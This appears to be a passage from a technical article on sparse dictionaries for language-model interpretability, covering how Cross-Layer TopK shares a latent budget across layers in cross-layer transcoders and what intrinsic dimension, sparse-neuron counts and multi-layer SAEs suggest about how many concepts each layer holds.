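The auxiliary term trains dead latents, those inactive for 250 training steps, to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. The same pooled ranking determines which dead latents take part. Before training, Zhuo and colleagues scale the MLP inputs and outputs at each layer to a common average length so that the layers with the longest vectors don't dominate the loss and the ranking. They also start with 3,600 active latents per token and lower the number to 360 over the first quarter of training. Starting high and then decreasing was also the schedule that found the right features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments.

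### When one more latent buys the same everywhere

A fixed number of active latents gives the lowest total error when one more latent would reduce the error by the same amount at every layer. Otherwise, moving a latent to a layer where it helps more would lower the total error.

To write this down for a CLT, let $k_l$ be the number of active latents that read at layer $l$, and $E_j$ the error at layer $j$. Minimising the total error with $\sum_l k_l$ held fixed gives

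$$-\sum_{j \ge l} \frac{\partial E_j}{\partial k_l} = \lambda \qquad \text{for every layer } l ,$$

provided that each additional latent helps less than the one before. The sum runs over layer $l$ and all later layers because a CLT latent can improve all of them. With a separate dictionary at each layer, only the term for $j = l$ remains, and the condition becomes the common price described earlier for SAEs. Cross-Layer TopK applies a version of this rule to each token. One cutoff score $\tau$ separates the latents that stay from those that don't, so if the outputs don't overlap, a latent just above the cutoff removes about $\tau^2$ of squared error at whichever layer it reads.

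The potential gain from sharing one budget across layers depends on how quickly error falls as latents are added. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with average budgets $k$ from 5 to 20 latents per layer and found that the average FVU fell as $k^{-0.13}$, so doubling the budget removes only about 9% of the error.

Suppose two layers have separate dictionaries and 10 latents each. Both follow this curve, but the first has an FVU of 10% and the second 40%. One more latent would lower FVU by about 0.13 percentage points at the first layer and 0.52 at the second, so latents should move to the second layer.

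| | Easy layer | Hard layer | Mean FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 latents, FVU 10% | 10 latents, FVU 40% | 25% |
| Best split | 4.5 latents, FVU 11.1% | 15.5 latents, FVU 37.8% | 24.4% |

With the best split, one more latent would remove about 0.32 points of error at either layer. The hard layer now has more than three times as many latents as the easy one, but the mean error has fallen by only 0.6 points.

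For any number of layers, write $F_l$ for the FVU at layer $l$ with an equal count $\bar{k}$, and $a$ for the exponent, here 0.13. The best allocation and the mean error it reaches are

$$k_l = \bar{k}\left(\frac{F_l}{M}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+a}}, \qquad M = \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_l F_l^{\frac{1}{1+a}}\right)^{1+a} .$$

When $a$ is close to zero, $M$ is close to the ordinary average of the $F_l$, so even a perfect allocation barely improves on an equal one. With $a = 0.5$, the two-layer example would improve from 25% to 23.3%.

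### The measured gain

Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs of the same width. Per-Layer TopK gives every layer exactly ten latents. Cross-Layer BatchTopK pools the budget across layers and across the tokens in a batch, and JumpReLU uses learned thresholds with a penalty on the total count. The last two columns of the table show how much of the model's computation a circuit graph traces through latents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

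| Method | Active latents per token | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

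Only the comparison with Per-Layer TopK isolates the effect of sharing, because those two CLTs have the same budget and training settings. Sharing lowers FVU by 0.57 points, or about 2% of the error, much as in the two-layer illustration. If Per-Layer TopK improves with its budget at the same rate, it would need about 17% more active latents to catch up, or roughly 420 per token instead of 360. A wider dictionary would also close the gap. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU falls as the $-0.16$ power of width, so about 14% more latents per layer would be enough. They give only one figure for each method, so it's hard to tell how much the gap might vary between training runs.

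JumpReLU's high error is not evidence against sharing, since JumpReLU can also distribute its latents freely across layers. Dead latents are not the main cause either. According to the two scaling curves, Cross-Layer TopK would have an FVU of about 26.3% with 452 active latents, and about 28.5% if it also had only as many live latents as JumpReLU. JumpReLU's FVU is 32.17%, so something else in its training must have gone worse. The penalty was meant to reduce the number of active latents to 360, but it weakens as the count approaches the target, and the count stalled at 452. Zhuo and colleagues also found that JumpReLU is sensitive to the strength of the penalty, because many latents die if the count falls too fast.

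Other researchers had better results with JumpReLU. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint report from several laboratories, describes experiments on GPT-2 in which JumpReLU was the best activation function for CLTs, though it needed more tuning than TopK. The report also mentions an early trial of a "global" TopK over all layers, which was competitive with ordinary TopK. This is about what we would expect if the true advantage of global TopK is around 2%.

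The batch version was 0.09 points better than Cross-Layer TopK during training but clearly worse afterwards, when thresholds replaced batch selection. Zhuo and colleagues set each latent's threshold to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over the batches where the latent was active at all. Latents tend to be active in bursts, so this average comes from batches where a latent was unusually strong. The threshold is therefore too high, especially for rare latents, and only 289 latents remain active. The lower count alone would raise FVU to about 27.8%, so most of the increase probably comes from which latents the thresholds remove. A single threshold for the whole dictionary, like the one Bussmann and colleagues used, would not have this bias against rare latents, so the result is weaker evidence against pooling over tokens than it looks.

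Without pooling over tokens, Cross-Layer TopK activates 360 latents for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare surname. BatchTopK was meant to avoid a fixed count per token in each layer, and Cross-Layer TopK fixes the count across the whole model instead. The small gain in training suggests that this does little harm here. One reason may be that Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens with extremely long vectors. Almost all of these are the first token of a text, which is the clearest case of a token that needs few latents.

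Fixing the total number of active latents makes training faster, but this is an argument for TopK over JumpReLU, not for sharing between layers, because Per-Layer TopK also fixes the total. When the number is known in advance, the decoder can look up only the active latents. This cut the time per training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds.

### Where the latents go

With ten active latents per token at every layer, FVU is about 5–12% at the first few layers, rises above 40% at layers 15 to 19, and falls below 4% at the last layer. When the layers share the budget, most of layers 10 to 22 average 12–14 active latents per token, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16. Layer 3 averages nearly as many, at 13.8. The average falls steadily over the last layers to 0.90 at layer 36, so some tokens have no active latent there.

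Over layers 5 to 27, the number of latents a layer receives correlates at 0.85 with its FVU under Per-Layer TopK. This range leaves out 13 layers, including those at both ends where the relation does not hold. Comparing the actual allocation with the formula for separate dictionaries shows how far the ends depart from this relation. The comparison below uses an exponent of 0.13 and the measured mean of 27.07% for $M$.

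| Layers | FVU with ten latents each | Latents by the formula | Latents under Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few | 5–12% | 2–5 | 13.8 at layer 3 |
| 15–19 | over 40% | at least 14 | up to 14.36 |
| Late, before the last | about 25% | 9 | falling towards 0.90 |
| 36 | under 4% | less than 2 | 0.90 |

The formula is about right for the middle of the model. It fails at the early layers because it treats each layer's latents as if they served only that layer. A latent at layer 3 can also write to the 33 layers after it with little overhead, so it may be worth having even though layer 3 is easy to reconstruct. The formula overvalues latents at late layers. A latent at layer 35 can improve only two outputs, and earlier latents have already reconstructed part of both.

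This also means that allowing ten latents per layer doesn't give every output the same number of latents. With Per-Layer TopK, the output of layer 1 comes from ten latents and the output of layer 36 from as many as 360. Sharing the budget improved layer 1 the most, lowering its FVU by 2.0 points even though the layer is easy to reconstruct, presumably because no earlier latents contribute to its output.

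Sharing improved 27 of the 36 layers and made the last nine worse. At layers 15 to 19, FVU fell by 1.3–1.6 points, though around two fifths of the variance remained unexplained. The largest increase was 2.2 points, at layer 35. Sharing is better on average, but it may be worse for a researcher who studies how a model prepares its output. In the multilingual models of Harrasse and colleagues, for example, a small set of late latents steered the output towards the right language. Under a shared budget, such latents would have to compete for the few active slots left for the last layers.

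JumpReLU has a similar profile but varies much more across layers, from 1.35 latents at the layer with the fewest to 28.49 at layer 16, which again has the most. Relative to the average layer, layer 16 has 1.4 times as many latents under Cross-Layer TopK and 2.3 times as many under JumpReLU. Both figures show where additional latents reduced this particular loss. They can't be read as the number of concepts at layer 16, because they differ even though the model, layer and kind of dictionary are the same.

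In the joint report from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues observed a somewhat different profile in other CLTs, where the number of active latents generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the final few layers. The Qwen results also show a drop at the end, but their high count at layer 3 doesn't fit a general rise. These profiles may not follow the model's own computation, because a CLT can use an early latent to produce what the model computes later.

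Extra latents should go to the layers where they reduce error most, and despite the correlation, those aren't always the harder layers. Suppose that at ten latents, one layer has an FVU of 40% and its error falls as $k^{-0.05}$, while another has an FVU of 20% and its error falls as $k^{-0.2}$. One more latent would remove about 0.2 points of FVU at the first layer and 0.4 at the second. Zhuo and colleagues measured the exponent only for the whole model, so nobody knows whether it is similar at every layer of Qwen.

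### Replacement and completeness

CLTs are meant for tracing circuits, so a lower average error is useful mainly if it leads to better circuits. To trace a circuit, a researcher replaces the model's MLP blocks with the CLT and draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the predicted next token. There is also an error node at every layer and token position, which represents what the CLT failed to reconstruct. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. A researcher can examine a path through latents step by step, but can't explain a path that starts at an error node.

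Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of the graph is free of such errors. Take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

gives the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length. The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token $t$ that goes back to the prompt's tokens, $E$, rather than to error nodes. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ it takes $f_v$, the share of the node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, and averages these shares with weights given by each node's influence on the prediction:

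$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}} ,$$

where the predicted token itself has a weight of 1.

Suppose the prediction receives 90% of its input from latents and 10% from errors, and the latents receive 80% of theirs from the prompt and 20% from errors. The replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the completeness score is $(1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8)/1.9 = 0.85$. Replacement falls with every additional step at which errors enter, whereas completeness stays high as long as each step is mostly explained.

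Zhuo and colleagues averaged replacement and completeness scores over 100 prompts. They kept only prompts where Qwen predicted the correct next token with a probability below about 82%, and where that token was rare and hadn't already appeared. Sharing the budget raised replacement from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. On an example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. The replacement gain from letting latents write across layers on that one prompt was about six times the gain from sharing the budget on Qwen.

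Sharing reduced the influence of errors by about 9%, from 0.423 to 0.383, even though FVU fell by only 2%. Better reconstruction may be only part of the reason. Moving latents away from the last layers could also shorten the paths in the graph, leaving fewer steps at which errors can enter. The other two CLTs fit this explanation. Cross-Layer BatchTopK, which has a shared budget, has about the same replacement score as Per-Layer TopK despite having fewer latents and a higher FVU. JumpReLU has a slightly higher replacement score than Per-Layer TopK despite a much higher FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that to its 452 active latents, which give influence more paths to follow, and both effects may contribute. Reporting the average path length for each CLT would help to separate the two effects.

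### One price for the whole CLT

CLTs had been dividing their latents unevenly between layers before Cross-Layer TopK. The recipe that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 has no fixed budget. It adds a penalty, summed over all latents at all layers, to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\,l} \rVert\, a_i^l\big) .$$

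The quantity inside the brackets is the score that Cross-Layer TopK ranks by, multiplied by a constant $c$. The tanh function is nearly proportional to small scores and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the penalty on a strong latent is close to $\lambda$ and barely grows if the latent becomes stronger. Since $\lambda$ is the same at every layer, training favours latents wherever they reduce the summed error most, as the equal-gain rule requires.

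The penalty also favours latents that write to many layers. Suppose a concept needs a vector of length 1 at each of nine layers, and $c \cdot a = 1$. Nine latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $9\lambda \tanh(1) \approx 6.9\lambda$. One latent that writes to all nine has a joint decoder length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so its penalty is $\lambda \tanh(3) \approx 1.0\lambda$. In Cross-Layer TopK, the single latent would take up one place in the budget instead of nine.

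Ameisen and colleagues report only totals for the whole model, which don't show how the latents divide between layers. They aimed for totals in the low hundreds because graphs of that density were interpretable in early trials. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, uses the same penalty and likewise gives only average counts, 10.0 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama 3.2 1B. The figures for Qwen are more informative because they are broken down by layer.

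Unlike this recipe, Cross-Layer TopK directly controls the total number of active features, which can change under a penalty when other settings change. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had to raise the penalty for larger dictionaries to keep this number from growing. With a fixed total, Zhuo and colleagues could measure the two exponents by varying the width and the budget separately. The penalty had always let the number of active features differ between layers. Per-Layer TopK prevents this, so part of what Cross-Layer TopK achieves is to allow it again.

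### What residual-stream SAEs would need

Layers can compete in a CLT because they are trained together on one loss. Residual-stream SAEs are usually trained separately. If a researcher trains one SAE at layer 5 and another at layer 20, each with 50 active latents, neither run measures whether a latent would be more useful at the other layer. The single-layer SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 also each have their own target.

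A budget can be shared across layers without a cross-layer model, so Zhuo and colleagues go too far when they write that the layer axis "exists only in cross-layer models". A researcher could pool the scores of separate dictionaries during joint training, and Lindsey and colleagues argued in 2025 that even per-layer transcoders should be free to distribute their latents unevenly. If only the average total matters, joint training isn't necessary, because separate SAEs with the same penalty per latent, as in the first Gemma Scope, already satisfy the equal-gain rule. Training then determines the total, and a researcher who wants a particular total has to adjust the common penalty until the counts add up to it.

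Sharing an exact budget on each token is harder because training would need the model's activations at every layer for the same token, with all the SAEs in memory together. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing a billion tokens of activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes, though a small buffer that refills during training avoids most of this storage.

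The layers would also need a common scale, as they do with a common penalty. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the length of residual stream vectors grows exponentially with depth. If the vectors at a late layer are ten times as long as those at an early one, and equally hard to reconstruct, the equal-gain rule with an exponent of 0.13 would give the late layer about 59 times as many latents. McDougall and colleagues prevent this in their multi-layer dictionaries by normalising each layer separately. But normalising treats a given share of error as equally important at every layer, and splicing reconstructions into the model shows that this isn't generally true.

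Repetition is a more basic obstacle to sharing a budget across residual-stream SAEs. MLP outputs are separate contributions to the stream, so a CLT's summed error counts each contribution once. Residual-stream SAEs count a persistent concept again at every layer, so a concept that lasts for 20 layers would use 20 of a token's active features, while one that appears at a single layer would use one. The budget would go largely to long-lived concepts, and a layer's share would partly reflect how much it inherited from earlier layers.

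Avoiding this requires latents that can serve several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained such crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, with a single target of 50 or 150 active latents for all four layers together. Each latent reads at one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. They first tried building the crosscoders by joining single-layer SAEs, but found that latents from different layers often represented nearly the same concept. To remove these duplicates, they go through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards and, for each latent they select, rule out the most similar latents at later layers. They then start training with a high target, based on the summed counts of the selected latents, and lower it over 50,000 steps. The layers now share one budget, but the number of active latents at each layer no longer means what it did for separate SAEs, because a concept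 that persists across layers is counted only at the layer where its latent reads.

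## Do models carry more concepts at some depths than at others?

Every layer profile so far depends on a budget or penalty that a researcher chose for a dictionary. Testing whether the model itself holds more concepts at some depths requires measurements that don't start from a target L0. Researchers have estimated how many features sparse coding needs at each layer, how many directions the activations vary in, and how many neurons are active in models trained to be sparse. They have also followed single latents from layer to layer. None of these measurements directly counts the concepts active on a token.

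Even without measurements, we have reason to expect few concepts at the input. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and, in some models, on its position. Ignoring position, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 possible vectors at this point. None of them can carry a concept that comes from context, such as "this sentence is a question", because attention has not yet brought in information from the other words. This argument applies only to the input and doesn't show how the number of concepts changes between the early layers and the last.

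### A weighted count from sparse coding

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to measure the profile. They studied four small versions of BERT, an older language model from Google that fills in masked words. They used sparse coding, which serves the same purpose as an SAE but has no encoder. It alternates between improving the dictionary and improving the strengths, $\alpha$, to minimise a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared error plus an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, averaged over the model's vectors.

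When Deng and colleagues counted the nonzero entries of $\alpha$ on synthetic data with a known number of active features, the count was too high. It also failed to recognise data with no sparse structure. For example, it could not reliably distinguish sparse datasets from one whose vectors pointed in random directions and included a few that were enormously long. This was probably because most of the vectors were so short relative to the longest that the penalty left them with few nonzero entries.

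Their preferred measure is the normalized loss. It divides the loss by the penalty and by the largest strength in each vector, averaged over all vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda\,\bar{\alpha}_{\max}} .$$

If the reconstruction is perfect and every active feature has the same strength, the result equals the number of active features. Otherwise, weaker features count for less, and any reconstruction error adds to the total.

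For the *fromage* token, the three active latents had strengths of 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9, and the squared error was 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a tenth of the largest strength, the normalized loss is $(0.04 + 0.3 \times 6.0)/(0.3 \times 3.0) = 2.04$. Turning on the faint "inside quotation marks" latent, at 0.2, removes the error and raises the sum of the strengths to 6.2. The raw count rises from three to four, while the normalized loss rises only from 2.04 to 2.07. This stability is the measure's main advantage, but it also lets a layer with many faint concepts score the same as a layer with a few strong ones.

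On synthetic data, the normalized loss followed the true value up to about 20 and then flattened. Feature strengths in that data were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a value of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features. The limit moved to about 16 with a wider dictionary and about 32 with more features in the data. Above the limit, the normalized loss would be about the same for a layer with 100 active features as for one with 200.

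In the BERT models, the normalized loss was generally lowest at the embedding layer, rose with depth and fell again in the last layers. Flattening only compresses differences between high values, so it can't have produced this hump, but it could have made the hump's height far from the true difference.

A more serious concern is that Deng and colleagues used the same penalty strength $\lambda$ throughout each BERT model. The best $\lambda$ in the synthetic tests was about a tenth of the largest strength, but they lacked the compute to adjust it for each BERT layer. The normalized loss is unaffected by the scale of the activations only if $\lambda$ grows with that scale. With a fixed $\lambda$, longer vectors get more active features, as they did when SAEs shared one penalty. BERT normalizes its vectors after each block, which probably limits this effect without removing it.

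The models are also tiny, with two to eight layers, so "the middle" is only a few layers wide. Deng and colleagues suggest that the late decline happens because the model extracts what it needs to predict the next token. But BERT predicts masked words instead, so the explanation would need to be adapted, and the profile may differ in models that generate text.

### How many directions the activations vary in

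There is more evidence on intrinsic dimension, including from models with billions of parameters. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a set of activations varies locally. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, and points on a crumpled sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) needs only two distances for each point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ is then $(1/m)^d$. For the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this gives

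$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i} ,$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the dimension that makes the observed ratios of the $n$ points most likely. The second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for 83% of points in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions. Three points with ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.08 would give an estimate of about 21.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) mainly studied transformers for proteins and images. In both, the dimension rose to an early peak and then fell. In the largest protein model, it fell from about 32 to a long plateau between 5 and 7. The larger image models had a second, shallower peak near the end. A first look at a language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, showed three peaks.

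Later work found a more regular pattern in language models. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) fed 20-word passages to five models of about seven billion parameters and took the vector of the last token at each of the 32 layers. The dimension generally peaked between layers 7 and 20, though in OPT the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak towards the end, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo.

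This profile comes from what the models learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their corpora, the dimension stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, whose developers released intermediate versions, the peak grew during training. Small classifiers that predict syntactic and semantic properties from the activations began to do fairly well at layers around the peak.

That last result doesn't show that the peak layers hold more concepts, because the model could drop some concepts as it adds others. Cheng and colleagues also found that texts with similar vectors at the peak often had dissimilar vectors at the input. By the peak, much of the information about the original token was no longer prominent. A layer that replaced 50 concepts about spelling with 50 about meaning would do better on the semantic tests without holding more concepts.

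### The 2026 measurements

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, repeated the measurement on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They used 100-word passages from Wikipedia. All six models had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak in the late layers.

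Their main experiment comes closer to measuring concepts because it changes the text in a controlled way. One set of sentences joins four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". A matching set replaces each "and" with "that", which nests the clauses inside one another. The other words and the last token are the same. The dimension was about equal for both sets in the early layers, but from around the main peak onwards it was higher for the nested sentences in every model.

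The nested sentences may activate more features, or they may activate the same number with strengths that vary more freely from sentence to sentence. The difference was weaker with three clauses and small or absent with two. Baroni and colleagues also found that dimension largely rises with the length of the text, so estimates from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

Estimates for smaller models are similar to one another. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied TwoNN to six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The estimated intrinsic dimension again peaked in the middle layers, and the peak ranged only from 19.2 in GPT-2 to 22.1 in Pythia-1B, although vector width ranged from 768 to 2,048. A second estimator, which uses more neighbours, gave peaks of 23 to 30 and last-layer values of 11 to 17, and the peak was 1.6 to 2.1 times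 the last-layer value.

The range may be narrow partly because Mabrok had only about 1,800 vectors per layer. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as many points, so the nearest neighbours in a sample this small may be far away. Estimates from so few points tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, which would bring the highest peaks closer to the others. Valeriani and colleagues point out that noise, by contrast, usually makes TwoNN overestimate the dimension, because the method uses only the smallest distances. They therefore repeated their estimates on ever smaller subsets and used the range where the result was most stable.

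The pattern also depends on which activations are measured. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated dimension in 28 models as they answered multiple-choice questions. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs but more gradual in the residual stream, roughly as we'd expect, since the stream also keeps the contributions of all earlier layers. Dimension may fall more steeply in the later layers here than on ordinary text, because only a few answer letters can follow the last token of each prompt.

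### Why dimension is not a feature count

If three latents are on at every token, always at the same strength, the active count is three. But every vector is identical, so the cloud is a single point and its dimension is zero. The active count and the dimension differ in other ways in other simple cases, all invented and free of noise.

| What is active | Active count per token | Intrinsic dimension |
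|---|---|---|
| Three latents, constant strengths | 3 | 0 |
| Three latents, strengths always in the same proportion | 3 | 1 |
| Three latents, strengths vary independently | 3 | 3 |
| One latent out of 1,000, strength varies | 1 | 1 |

The count and the dimension agree in the third row because the latents vary independently, but real features often vary together. For example, a French text activates features for French words, French grammar and accented letters together. Dimension also doesn't measure how many different concepts a layer can represent. In the last row, 1,000 latents trace out 1,000 separate lines, but each line has a dimension of one.

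Dimension can also exceed the number of active features. A little noise in every direction gives the cloud more dimensions without activating any feature. A single concept with a circular structure, such as the time of day, traces out a curve that needs two coordinates, so it is unclear even how many latents a dictionary would give it.

Dimension is also a property of a set of vectors, so a single token has an active count but no dimension. In the experiments with one vector per text, the estimate reflects how the last-token vectors vary across texts and leaves out what they share. If every passage comes from Wikipedia, a feature for "encyclopedic English" may be active on all of them and add almost nothing to the dimension.

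The published numbers are consistent with this distinction. The dimension peaks at about 20, a tenth of the L0 of about 200 estimated from decoder similarity for Gemma and Llama. Both numbers could be right if many features are nearly constant or vary together. For the same reason, a doubling of the dimension between two layers is not a reason to double L0.

### Active neurons in sparse models

Another approach avoids dictionaries by training the language model to use few neurons. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP block. A ReLU sets inactive neurons to exactly zero, so counting the active ones requires no estimation.

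Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models of up to two billion parameters this way, mainly to make them more efficient to run. They added a penalty on the sum of the neurons' activations, with the same weight at every layer. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a block were active per token without the penalty, and 29 with the recommended penalty. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell only slightly, from 46.4% to 46.2%.

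The first two layers of this sparse model had the fewest active neurons per token on average. The average then rose to a pronounced hump in the first half of the network, peaking around layer 6. Within a single layer, the busiest tokens often had more than ten times as many active neurons as the average token, and these maximums followed no clear pattern with depth. Counts therefore often differed much more between tokens than between layers, which supports letting the count vary by token regardless of how the average changes with depth.

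Cetin and colleagues also compared the number of active neurons across tokens. Few neurons were active on pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", or on the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Many were active on "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". A similar contrast, between a comma and a rare surname, motivates BatchTopK.

The hump moves when the penalty changes, however.

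| Penalty | Average active neurons | Layer profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 911 | First few layers lowest, peak around layer 13 |
| Recommended | 29 | First two layers lowest, peak around layer 6 |
| Five times the recommended | Less than 1 | First layer lowest, peaks around layer 2 and at the last layer |

The three models were trained separately, so each may really organise its concepts differently. But the first two have the same architecture and training data and nearly the same accuracy, and their peaks are about seven layers apart, so the task of predicting text doesn't fix the position of the peak. All three models share only the low activity at the very start. A layer profile measured in one sparse model is poor evidence about where an ordinary model, trained without a penalty, has its peak.

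### Few neurons per token, many per batch

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per block and no sparsity penalty. For each layer, they measured the share of neurons active on one token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

| Layer | On one token | In a sequence | In a batch |
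|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The number of active neurons per token again has a hump in the early middle, at layers 1 to 3. Over a batch, the last layer uses the most distinct neurons, about 31,300 compared with 4,400 at layer 0, even though it has fewer active on an average token (about 980 compared with 1,340).

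"More concepts at this layer" can therefore mean more at once or more in total, and a layer can have more in one sense but fewer in the other. If neurons were features, the last layer would need a wide dictionary with a low L0, and layer 0 would need a narrow dictionary with a somewhat higher L0. Neither a single width nor a single L0 would then suit every layer.

Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between the counts per token and per batch. With only six layers, that is too weak to show that the two counts generally move in opposite directions. The low batch count at layer 0 is more robust, since it remained the lowest of the six at all four learning rates they tried, although it ranged from 13% to 37%. In a 14-layer model, layer 6 also used a very small share of its neurons, so the share doesn't simply rise from the first layer to the last.

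### Neurons are not concepts

Active neurons can be counted exactly, but their number may differ from the number of active concepts. In a network with superposition, one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept can be spread over many neurons. Training a model to use 29 neurons per token may narrow what each neuron represents, or it may pack more concepts into each one. Cetin and colleagues measured speed and accuracy but didn't measure what the neurons represent.

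One result from Cetin and colleagues suggests that the numbers of active neurons and active latents can even move in opposite directions. The first few tokens of a sequence had far more active neurons than later ones, which they attribute to the lack of earlier context. But Gemma Scope's SAEs had almost no error on the first few tokens after the start token, which suggests that there was little information to describe. Both could be true, because a block may need a lot of computation to interpret a word without context, even if its input vector contains little information. The neuron count would then reflect the amount of computation more than the amount of information in the vector.

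The two neuron studies also measure only the MLP blocks, so, like a transcoder, they miss concepts that the residual stream carries but the current block doesn't use.

### Concepts that stay and concepts that pass

The number of concepts in the residual stream depends on how many each layer adds and how long they last. If every layer adds ten new concepts and each lasts five layers, the stream holds about 50 at any depth beyond the first few layers. If each lasts 20 layers, it holds up to 200. A hump in the number of concepts at middle depths could therefore occur because the blocks there add more concepts or because concepts last longer there.

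*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) examines how many layers latents stay active across. It trains a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers, treating the vector at each layer as a separate training example. The same latent can then be active at any depth, so there is no need to match latents between dictionaries. The method can show whether the same latents are active at one layer and the next, but not which layers hold more concepts, because it fixes the number of active latents (32 per layer in the main experiments).

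They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they treated the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ as a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})} ,$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the latent's activation at layer $\ell$. A latent active at only one layer has a variance of zero. If it is equally active at all of 12 layers, the variance is about 12. One can compute this variance for single tokens or pool the activations from many tokens first. For example, a latent that is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another has a variance of zero on each token but 9 when the two are pooled.

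The result closely resembled this example. In Pythia models, the pooled variance was about a hundred times the variance for a single token. A latent was often active at just one layer on a given token, but that layer varied between tokens. In larger models, where the vectors at neighbouring layers are more similar, latents were more often active at several layers.

Separate SAEs could still count the same concept again at each layer even if most latents last for only one layer, because a latent can switch off while its concept remains.

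One possible reason is drift, meaning that a concept's direction rotates with depth. A latent in the multi-layer SAE has the same direction at every layer, so different latents have to represent a drifting concept at different layers. A crosscoder latent has its own direction at each layer and can follow the rotation. Drift could therefore explain why Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder needed far fewer active latents than separate SAEs, even though individual latents in the multi-layer SAE were short-lived. Lawson and colleagues tested for drift with the tuned lens, a set of learned transformations that map each layer's vectors into the final layer's space, and their findings stayed much the same. This is evidence against a simple change of coordinates, but the lens is fitted to reproduce the model's predictions, so it may not line up individual concepts.

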